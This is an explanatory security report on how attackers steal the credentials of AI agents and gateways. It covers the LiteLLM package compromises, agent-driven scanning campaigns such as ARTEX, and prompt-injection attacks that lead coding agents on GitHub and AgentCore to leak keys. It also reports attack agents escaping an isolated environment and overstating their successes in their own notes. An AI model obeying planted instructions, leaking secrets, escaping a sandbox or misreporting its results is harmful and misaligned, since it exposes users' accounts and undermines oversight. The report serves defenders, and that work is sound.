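The malicious version of Trivy copied LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft in GitHub's build service, but Dholakia and Jaff, who maintain LiteLLM, say that everything ran on another service, CircleCI. They are the better source for their own setup, and the theft works the same way on either service.

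On March 24, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The malicious code never entered the main branch of the project's GitHub repository, so a user who read the source code there would not have found it.

In the first version, the malware sat in the gateway component and ran when a program loaded that component. The second version added a file that Python processes every time it starts. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) cites the security firm Endor Labs as saying that any Python program on the machine could therefore set off the theft, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

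LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the secrets the malware collected: environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, database passwords, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Researchers at the security firm JFrog also found that it took cryptocurrency wallets, private encryption keys and records of typed commands. The malware then tried to spread through Kubernetes and install a backdoor for later access.

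None of these lists includes the login files of a coding agent. The malware took all environment variables, where many MCP servers and agents keep their keys, so it did not need to target agents specifically. Okta (2026) says that developers who try out agents often use fixed tokens to connect them to live company systems. In Okta's view, the harm to each victim depended largely on whether it revoked the stolen tokens before the thieves used them and whether the tokens worked from an unfamiliar computer.

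### How long the packages were available, and who was hit

The two main accounts disagree on how long the packages were live. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI, the registry that quarantined them, says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is much more plausible because its first user report came 79 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40-minute window would already have ended.

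The number of downloads also suggests the longer period. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000 installs of all versions together. PyPI used the same rate to estimate that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest. Users who had pinned an older version or ran the official packaged version of the gateway got no malware.

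The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since a build system may download the same package many times a day. Better evidence came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of them, all copied from build machines, to 2,488 company domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. Another firm, CloudSEK, counted almost the same number of organizations in about 434,000 files. The totals are so close that both firms probably examined the same data, so the second count adds little independent support.

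CloudSEK stresses that its count measures exposure, not confirmed break-ins. Identifying the exposed companies also takes some work. One file contained the email address of an employee at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the servers it described belonged to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many other files have no identifiable owner, so a company can be in the archive with no way of hearing about it.

Most of the secrets described so far came from ordinary software. They were cloud keys and secrets that connect programs to Salesforce or the chat service Slack. The archive also contains API keys for accounts with AI providers.

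### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with separate environments for each step and short-lived publishing tokens. On October 21, 2026, that system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. This time, the attack centered on an agent's credential.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes a company's investigation into a breach of its experimental platform for running agents. On May 27, someone committed a configuration file with the platform's master key to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform.

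The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. This was the personal token of the organization's owner, with full access to every repository, rather than a service account's token with narrow rights. The attacker used it to run build jobs that extracted the tokens of two more engineers. Earlier in the week of the release, the company had relaxed a rule that one approval must come from an account locked to a particular device. With two engineers' tokens, the attacker could start the release as one person and approve it as the other.

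The first public accounts of the theft were different. On October 22, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company then believed the attacker had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal gateway. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and treats the later investigation as authoritative. The company had also observed that Claude Code sometimes puts a user's GitHub token into text that a gateway may log, which is a weakness whether or not it contributed to this theft.

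The short-lived publishing tokens did not help because the attacker took control of the system authorized to request them, and so did not need to steal one. A valid signature was no protection either, since it proves only that a package came from LiteLLM's release system.

The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters and was downloaded roughly 49,000 times. About a fifth of installs took the newest version, down from nearly half in March, based on PyPI's method from March and LiteLLM's higher download rate in October. The comparison is rough because the download counts come from different sources and the rate varies over the day. The drop would fit with more users having pinned their versions after March. But the October attack also reached the official packaged gateway, which the March attack had not affected. Docker images under the commonly used "latest" label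 contained the malware for more than two and a half hours.

The malware had also changed. Besides cloud and developer credentials, it searched for browser logins, cookies and the authentication files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. On a LiteLLM gateway, it tried to copy the gateway's stored keys for all its model providers. Criminals also attack running gateways directly, without a poisoned package. Researchers at the security firm Socket caution that the malware's code shows what the attackers wanted, not what they obtained from any particular victim.

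Help Net Security reports that the security firm Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after stealing them, and checking whether they gave access to AI models. The keys belonged to ordinary software. A company that learned of the attack the next morning and removed the package would have been too late to protect them.

### What protects against a poisoned package

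PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every package along with a checksum, a short value computed from the package's contents. The installer rejects any package that doesn't match, which keeps out new malicious releases until a developer updates the lock file.

For updates, PyPI suggests a waiting period, in which the installer ignores any package release less than, say, three days old. A waiting period would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. It would not stop malware that goes unnoticed for longer, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. Microsoft advises npm users to switch off the scripts that packages run during installation, which would have blocked the 14 lookalikes as they were built. Blocking install scripts offers little protection against malware like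 that in LiteLLM, which ran when a program loaded the package or when Python started.

These measures also have to cover packages that an agent installs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) cites Google's assessment that coding assistants have sped up development so much that people probably examine outside packages less carefully. If an agent adds a package, perhaps nobody has examined it.

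### The group that sells AI credentials

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, had made money from stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's September report adds that TeamPCP collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Whoever uses a stolen key may therefore have had no part in the theft, and a key that hasn't been misused within a few weeks of an infection may still be misused later.

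The group has also adapted its malware to coding agents. Its program Dustmaker can take tokens out of the memory of GitHub's build machines, so keeping a secret out of files is not enough to protect it there. Dustmaker also places files in the hidden project folders where coding assistants keep their settings. Few developers look there, and unfamiliar files don't stand out. According to Mitchell, some of these files make the assistant run the attacker's scripts. Deleting the poisoned package would leave those files in place, so the assistant could restart the malware the next time someone opens the project.

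SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6780 has also published altered copies of MCP servers. This disguise makes credential theft easier because users give an MCP server the tool credential it needs during setup, whereas ordinary malware has to search the computer for secrets.

### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its user's computer and has wide access to the system. Attackers can use its skills to deliver malware, much as they use software packages. In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported security risks in these skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed malicious packages that posed as OpenClaw skills and contained hidden routines for running commands on the user's machine. Such a skill can download more malware or search for and steal local data. The malicious weather skill that Chen and colleagues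 found on another marketplace worked similarly.

A legitimate skill can also expose a login by storing it insecurely, which lets an infostealer that reaches the computer by another route steal it. Google describes this as a risk but gives no example of it happening. The stolen credentials would be the agent's own, since the user gave them to OpenClaw so that it could act on the user's behalf.

OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub, its public marketplace. The scanner examines what the code does and approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. This makes it harder to publish a skill that obviously steals credentials, but Google notes that malicious skills are difficult to tell apart from legitimate ones. When a skill sends a credential over the network, the scanner has to determine whether the destination is correct.

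## How do attackers find exposed AI servers and leaked keys at scale?

Attackers can find some credentials by searching public code and servers open to the internet. Unlike infostealers and poisoned packages, these searches don't require deceiving anyone or getting malware onto a computer. Automated programs have run them for years. In 2026, attackers began using AI agents to run them on a large scale, and an agent can also decide what to do with whatever it finds.

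### Why attackers look for AI servers

Suppose the bicycle wholesaler expands to five agents, which use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Copying three provider keys into each agent would create 15 copies to protect, so the company installs an AI gateway such as LiteLLM. The gateway stores the three provider keys and issues each agent a key that works only at the gateway. If one agent leaks its key, the company can revoke that key alone. But an attacker who takes over the gateway may get all three provider keys.

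Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three AI servers with different functions. Depending on its function, such a server can expose provider keys, gateway-issued keys, database logins or the machine's computing power. On a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers collected secrets from the running program and data from its database, and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

Agent builders such as Dify and Langflow, which let people assemble agents and chatbots on a web page, also attract attackers. They keep provider keys in their settings, and some can run code. An MCP server usually holds tool credentials, such as a database login, instead of keys to model accounts.

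Many of these servers are easy to enter. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon saw attackers try default administrator passwords, including LiteLLM's default master key, and open management pages that had no login. Attackers also looked for unfinished installations, where the first visitor can take control. Some attacks used known flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, another agent builder, and both projects have released fixes. The gateway One API and related gateways have a flaw that lets attackers skip the login, which still had no named fix in mid-November 2026.

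Login is also optional under the MCP standard. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 on May 6, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys and Kubernetes* (2026). Better detection may explain part of the rise. Roughly 90 of the services advertised a tool that runs commands on the server, which could let a visitor read every secret available to the server's program.

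### How the search works

Attackers can find exposed AI servers through companies such as Censys and Shodan, which constantly contact internet addresses, record the replies and sell access to the results. Most AI servers reply in a recognizable way, so attackers can look up every known copy of a particular program and rarely have to scan the whole internet themselves. Amazon's attackers also searched software packages, container images, text-sharing sites, Telegram channels and public records of website certificates.

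Attackers next check whether a server will run a model for a stranger by sending a short prompt, often just a greeting, and seeing whether an answer comes back. Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, set up decoy servers solely to attract attackers and record what they do. The decoys imitated LiteLLM, OpenClaw and two other AI programs. Between February 22 and June 3, 2026, they received about 60,000 such requests from 235 addresses.

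Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attackers can start trying to exploit a server within hours of it appearing in scan results. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In the main campaign, one set of machines searched for open servers, a second tested them, and a marketplace resold access to them.

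### How soon a new server comes under attack

On December 3, 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presented a year of data from MadPot, its network of tens of thousands of decoys. Infobae (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose ninefold, from about 680,000 in the first quarter to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against the other technologies Amazon monitors rose by about 80%.

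The figures measure attackers' interest, not thefts, because the decoys hold no real keys. They depend on how many decoys imitate AI software, and neither Infobae nor Clubic (2026) reports that number. According to Clubic, more than 70% of the AI attacks that Amazon saw in 2026 were new to its data, and nearly half of the new ones targeted flaws first published that year. A company that updates its AI software every few months would patch many of these flaws after attackers had started targeting them.

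The median delay before a new decoy came under attack fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, but reports differ on what Amazon timed. Infobae describes it as the time from a decoy's launch to the first AI exploit, and Clubic also refers to a first attack. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes it as the time to first contact.

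Infobae's version fits best with what Amazon had published before. In an older description of MadPot, AWS wrote that internet scanners discover a new decoy within about 90 seconds and that break-in attempts follow three minutes later on average. If 107 minutes were the time to first contact, attackers would have become much slower at finding servers. The figure therefore probably measures how long a new server is online before somebody tries an attack designed for AI software. The shortest delay of the year was 87 seconds. A gateway left unsecured for a few hours may be attacked in that time.

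### ARTEX and the campaign that paid for itself

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator states a goal in plain language. A planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents run security tools and use a language model to interpret the results. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the operator has to connect it to one.

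A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on July 26, 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*. In October, after the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to breach a South Korean finance company, the developer denied involvement and withdrew the code. By then, other people had made more than 12,000 copies.

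One break-in was apparently an accident. A security researcher was testing ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. The application accepted a predictable credential that belonged to ordinary software and was meant only for developers' own machines.

Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, reported that ARTEX agents sent requests to the company's MadPot decoys between October 3 and November 5, 2026. Amazon had made these decoys look like services for running language models, and the agents used them as their model. Amazon's evidence on ARTEX comes from the agents' working notes.

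An agent's software resends its instructions, earlier tool results and notes at every step, so each request gave Amazon an updated record of the operation. The attackers were collecting access to other people's models and had probably picked up the decoys the same way.

In the most prominent campaign, AI agents searched for exposed AI applications, extracted the model providers' API keys stored in them and tested each key with a call to the provider. The agents added working keys to a shared pool and used them to run the models for the next round of searching. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* quotes Amazon calling this a "self-sustaining operation". Presumably, some of the stolen keys belonged to accounts that served agents, and others to accounts that served chatbots or simpler programs.

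The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and avoid government sites and targets in mainland China. The agents graded their findings on three levels: level 1 was a lead, level 2 was a key that worked in a call, and level 3 was a measurable payoff, such as readable data or a balance to spend.

They also gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days. Most confirmed leaks from 2022 still worked when GitGuardian retested them four years later, which suggests that this rule made the operators pass over many live credentials. They may have assumed that other thieves had already used up the old ones.

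The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon said the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them and that it could not independently verify every outcome, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Agents write their own notes on whether an attack succeeded, and they can mistake an error page for a working login. The search company Perplexity examined similar notes after an attack on its own systems and warned that agents can overstate partial access, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

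The campaign may have started before October 3 and continued after November 5. Moses gives these only as the dates of the captured requests, while Cybernews writes that the campaign began on the first date and that Amazon's decoys disrupted it on the second. Amazon attributes the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. Its reasons include prompts in simplified Chinese, computers set to Chinese time and the choice of targets.

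The FBI published an alert about ARTEX on November 13, the same day as Amazon's post. Cybernews points out that the alert summarizes 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it adds little independent confirmation. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that, according to the alert, attackers most often connect ARTEX to models from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family, so an attacker could probably afford this kind of search without stolen keys.

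Another advantage of running an attack agent on a victim's account is that the attacker stays anonymous and avoids a ban by the model provider. The security company Symantec noticed this in the summer of 2026 when it captured a different agent, also using a decoy that posed as an AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools. The decoy did not run those tools, so the capture shows how the attacker designed the agent but not how well it worked.

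### Ten seconds from theft to test

In late August 2026, two researchers left fake AWS credentials on decoy servers, in files that looked like settings a developer had carelessly published. Each credential raised an alarm when someone tried it, and none gave useful access. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, by one of the two researchers (hrbrmstr, 2026), gives the number of credentials taken as 53 in the summary and 52 in the text.

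The article attributes the thefts to six machines that attackers rented from Google's cloud and used over six days. On August 29, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds after the decoy created them, it made 19 calls to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, requesting the cheapest text model. Amazon refused all 19 calls. On September 3, a machine in Brussels took one credential and tried it on the same model, again after ten seconds. According to the summary, this happened after every theft, but hrbrmstr documents the ten-second interval only for these two.

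A thief who wanted to use a model would probably pick a better one than the cheapest, but the cheapest is enough to check whether a key works before selling it. hrbrmstr offers this explanation and two others: the thief may have wanted cheap use in bulk, or a quick way to learn what else the credential permits. Another operator used planted credentials to check how many emails and text messages the account could send, and made 34 calls in one second.

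The planted credentials imitated those of ordinary software. But the scanner also requested the settings files of several coding assistants, including Cursor's list of MCP servers, and files containing OpenAI and Anthropic keys. One scan of a badly configured server could therefore collect an agent's tool credentials, keys for model accounts and a company's cloud keys.

The scanner disguised its requests as those of AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot, to get past filters. A site's owner can detect a fake GrokBot by checking whether its requests come from an address that xAI uses. The number of thefts doesn't show how many real servers leak, because the researchers set up the decoys to give their files to anyone who asked.

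### Finding keys in public code

An agent can also search code for secrets without a dedicated scanner. GitGuardian tested this with a version of ARTEX that had none. Its researchers built a simulated GitHub repository and hid nine credentials in settings files, earlier commits and side branches (parallel versions of the code). Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, and others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

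GitGuardian reports in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* that an AI agent found eight of nine secrets in every run in which it investigated. It began searching for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned them. One was an AWS key that the researchers had deleted in the commit after the one that added it. The agent used only the search commands programmers use every day.

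The model refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only the search. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November, an ARTEX agent was stealing data five minutes after it began searching GitHub.

A small repository with nine planted secrets is easy to search, and an ordinary scanner can also read old commits. With the agent, though, nobody has to choose a scanner or sort its results. GitGuardian lists about 45 agent-based attack frameworks, counting copies and variants, and only four include a secret scanner.

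Agents may also be better at finding secrets that scanners miss, such as the ordinary-word passwords in Claude Code's settings files, because a language model can often tell from the surrounding command that a word is a password. GitGuardian's test did not compare the agent with a scanner, so this advantage remains unmeasured.

### A harvest in under six hours

Google's threat researchers described a case in which AI agents did all the credential collection. An attacker, probably after money, had already broken into an organization's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in less than six hours. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the attacker stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

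The written instructions were playbooks for different parts of the job. Without manual help, the agents scanned other systems for flaws, collected the credentials, fixed technical problems and changed network addresses. Because they worked from inside the victim's cloud account, their requests came from a legitimate organization's addresses. A company that blocks known criminal addresses would have let those requests through.

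The six hours do not include the first break-in, and Biometric Update doesn't break the credentials down by type. Google separately found an exposed server where another automated system stored more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for AI services and cloud platforms.

### What is new, and what isn't

Default passwords, servers without logins and keys in old commits were problems long before anyone used agents to exploit them. Symantec found no new technique in the agent it captured, and Google's researchers call the current use of ARTEX and similar tools unsophisticated but effective. Sean Malone, security chief at the identity company BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an attack on an AI gateway also followed an old pattern. The intruders guessed their way into a cloud server and installed a cryptocurrency miner, which he says attackers have done since at least 2018. He thinks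 the gateway mattered because it holds many credentials in one place, which increases the damage from a familiar break-in.

Attackers were finding leaked keys quickly even before 2026, though the tests seen that year were faster. In June 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub, and attackers tried it within minutes, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. They didn't use it heavily until about 40 days later, when they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

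Attackers' interest in AI servers has grown a lot. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that the security company GreyNoise ran several decoy MCP servers in 2025, one of them with a deliberately exposed key, and saw no attacks specific to MCP. By the end of January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic in Pillar Security's study. The two companies used different decoys, so their results don't measure the trend precisely.

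Some attackers still aim only a small share of their attacks at AI software. The Chinese security group XLab measured attacks by NadMesh, a network of hijacked machines that appeared in July 2026, and found that at most 0.78% targeted MCP, even though MCP is at the top of the network's target list. More than half targeted Docker and Jenkins, two long-established tools for running and building software. The Hacker News reports that NadMesh's operator claimed 3,811 stolen AWS keys on a control panel, but several of the panel's figures contradict one another.

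Attacks by agents were also rare until recently. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used hidden instructions and response times to identify language models among the visitors to a decoy. In about three months, they found 8 possible AI agents among 8.1 million attacks. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet, according to an FBI alert described by The Vanguard USA. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft of AWS* reports that Censys counted 1,465 machines. Some of their operators may be legitimate testers.

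The attack on Perplexity shows how persistent an agent can be. The attacker wanted access to the models on Amazon Bedrock and used Cairn, another free penetration testing program. On November 2, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Over 14 hours, it also guessed more than 3,300 names for files that might contain secrets, but didn't manage to open any files. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends but later used 19 of them as starting points for new attempts.

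Some of the requests tried to exploit the way cloud machines get credentials. A program on a cloud machine can fetch temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. If an attacker can choose which web address the program opens, the program may fetch those credentials and pass them to the attacker. Perplexity's servers checked every outgoing address and blocked these attempts.

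The same agent did better at two other companies. At one, it found an OAuth credential that someone had deleted from the code but never revoked. It used the credential to take over a customer's workspace and get temporary AWS credentials, but these had no permission to use Bedrock. At the other, it entered through an exposed management interface on a demonstration server and collected stored passwords and cloud credentials, but Amazon's service rejected its attempts to reach the models. Help Net Security does not identify any of the credentials in these attacks as belonging to an AI agent.

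Persistent attacks can still fail. In September 2026, Cairn agents attacked universities in East Asia for about 48 hours. They spent more than six hours on one server and tried over 30,000 username and password combinations without getting in. They also spent 16 hours on a database without gaining control of it.

In the same operation, though, the agents discovered a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for medical imaging research. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server, and gained full control in a later session. The developers had no fix at the time, so the university could have protected the server only by limiting who could reach it or what the program was allowed to do.

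## How can an agent be made to hand over its own credentials?

An attacker can also get a credential without malware or a badly configured server, by persuading the agent to give it away. The bicycle wholesaler's agent reads every email sent to the complaints address, and it has a GitHub token in its environment. If an email gets the agent to look up the token and include it in the reply, the sender can use the token from any computer.

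### Three conditions

This kind of theft requires an agent that reads text an attacker controls, can access a secret, and has a way to send it out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. If only staff could write to the office agent, a stranger couldn't give it instructions. If the agent couldn't read its own token, it couldn't send it. And if it could only save draft replies for an employee to check, the token would probably not get out.

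Microsoft (2026) recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which is based on these conditions and under which an automated agent should never have all three capabilities at once. Microsoft's third capability covers any power to change things as well as a channel for secrets, and an attacker can do harm with the power to change things alone. In a copy of a large documentation project, Microsoft found a feature request that led an AI bot step by step to add hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the page would have stolen its visitors' session tokens, even though the bot's own credentials never leaked.

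An agent can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. Willison (2026), a programmer, described an attack on Claude's tool for opening web pages. A hostile site told Claude to find the user's profile by clicking through an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. The site's owner could then read the user's name from the sequence of pages Claude requested. The attack also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic stopped it by no longer letting the tool follow links in pages it had fetched. Claude could still read hostile pages and still knew the user's name, but it could no longer send the name out by following links on those pages.

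### The file-reading tool in Claude Code's GitHub Action

GitHub Actions runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, using a temporary machine called a runner. Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent there, for example to answer new issues or review proposed changes. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. The runner holds the key to the owner's Anthropic account and often a GitHub token or cloud credentials too. The agent's job may also include posting comments, so an ordinary setup can meet all three conditions.

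Anthropic had guarded against part of this problem by letting the agent's command tool run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the secrets removed. The sandbox turned on automatically in workflows that people without write access to the repository could trigger. But the file-reading tool ran inside the agent's main process, which still had the key in its environment variables. Linux makes a process's environment variables readable as a file, so the tool could read the key.

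Microsoft demonstrated the theft in its own lab with the sandbox protection on. Claude followed planted instructions that described the task as a compliance review and output the key in a slightly altered form. GitHub hides keys it recognizes in comments and logs, but it didn't recognize the altered one, which an attacker could easily restore. The key could leave in a comment, a web request or a public log, depending on the workflow's settings. An attacker can check those settings in advance if the repository is public.

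Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026. Anthropic fixed it on May 5, in Claude Code version 2.1.128, by making the file-reading tool reject a number of these special files. The fix closed the route Microsoft had used to reach the secret but, by Microsoft's description, left the tool outside the sandbox. An AI model that Microsoft set to probe the running system found nothing useful in an hour. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw only after they gave the model the code and directed its work.

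Other researchers kept finding leaks in the same product. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents in their default configurations on their vendors' own repositories, and extracted secrets from Anthropic's agent. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic patched each flaw he found, and that Meged used each patch to work out where to look next. His last method needed no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs.

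Meged attributes the flaws to the harness, the software around the model that approves commands and publishes their output. One part approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the output by default. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they leak the secret.

### Temporary cloud credentials in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs customers' agents in Amazon's cloud. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that each agent's virtual machine gets temporary AWS credentials from a metadata service at an internal address, like the one the attacker tried to reach through Perplexity's servers. An agent that opens web addresses on request is an easier target because the attacker can ask it to open the metadata service's address.

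Zenity Labs found that a single prompt could make an AgentCore agent query this service and give the attacker the agent's own credentials, which let it use other Amazon services. The credentials were temporary, but their default permissions were very broad. According to SC Media, a thief could list the other agents in the same AWS account and region, download their source code and read their stored conversations with users. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced similar access to a setup tool that created the permissions automatically.

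Zenity disclosed its findings to AWS in December 2025, and the two repairs came seven months apart:

- By February 2026, AgentCore accepted only version 2 of the metadata service. A program must now request a session token before it can ask for credentials, which defeats an attacker who can only make the agent open an address.
- In September 2026, AWS dealt with the excessive permissions.

Between the repairs, anyone who obtained the credentials another way could still have used the broad permissions. Version 2 also does little to stop an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can make both requests.

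BeyondTrust found ways to expose credentials in AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents run code they have written. In its developer kit, a specially written package name could run as a command and reveal the sandbox's temporary credentials. AWS replaced its list of forbidden characters with a stricter check, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too, and AWS issued a second fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* notes that the attack worked only if someone had attached permissions to the sandbox and untrusted text could reach the installation function. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach permissions when the code doesn't need AWS, so that the sandbox holds no credentials.

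The sandbox could also leak data through the domain name system (DNS). Its restricted mode reported that network access was off but still allowed lookups of website names. A lookup can carry data in the name itself, and if an attacker owns the domain, the lookup reaches the attacker's server. In March 2026, BeyondTrust's researchers used such lookups to send commands into the sandbox and extract files, including credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS considered this intended behavior and changed the documentation instead of the product. Customers who need real isolation have to run the sandbox in their own private network.

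### Comments, titles and branch names

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a method that uses GitHub both to send an agent malicious instructions and to retrieve the stolen credentials. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The exposed credentials were model-provider keys and GitHub tokens belonging to the repository that ran the agent, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post.

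A flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, disclosed two weeks earlier, is a useful comparison. The table draws on VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

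| Agent | Attacker's text | Secret within reach | Channel | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | Anthropic key, GitHub token | Comment or job log | Blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | Issue comment | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | GitHub and Copilot tokens | Commit | Called it a known architectural limitation |
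| Codex | Branch name | User's GitHub OAuth token | Task output or network request | Checked input, limited the token's scope and lifetime |

In the three Comment and Control cases, the agent wrote the secret to GitHub, where the attacker could read it. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses doesn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to write to GitHub. The Claude and Gemini attacks started automatically. The Copilot attack required someone on the victim's side to assign the issue to the agent, but that person was unlikely to notice anything wrong because GitHub doesn't display hidden comments on the page.

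None of the three vendors' responses removed any of the conditions for the attack. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent kept the same tools and that Anthropic's still had more tools than a security review needs. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic had rated the problem critical and paid a $100 bounty.

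The Codex flaw was in the software that sets up each task, so exploiting it didn't require persuading a model. Before Codex starts a task, it prepares a container with a copy of the code. The setup software put the name of the chosen branch into a command without checking it, so a command hidden in the name could also run. Phantom Labs, BeyondTrust's research group, used this to extract the short-lived token that Codex used to access the user's repositories. An attacker needed access to a repository to create the branch, but could then have stolen tokens from everyone who used Codex on it.

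Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this kind of flaw, called command injection, by making the software treat a branch name only as a name. Comment and Control has no equally reliable fix, because the agent has to read and interpret comments to do its job.

### Project settings that redirect traffic

An attacker who controls a server between the agent and its model provider can also copy the provider key and the conversation so far, without using prompt injection.

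*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, showed how a project could redirect this traffic. One setting in a file that teams share through a project controlled where Claude Code sent its requests. An attacker could set it to the address of their own server, publish the file in a useful-looking project, and wait for developers to download it.

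When a developer opened the project, Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full API key, before asking whether they trusted the project. Answering no was too late to prevent the theft. The key was for the developer's Anthropic account, and could also give a thief access to files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace.

Check Point reported the flaw on October 28, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by holding back all requests until the user accepts the project. Anthropic had already fixed two related flaws that let a project's settings run commands on the developer's machine. These protections now depend on whether developers choose to accept a project, and many consider settings files harmless. Donenfeld and Vanunu advise developers to check these files as carefully as code.

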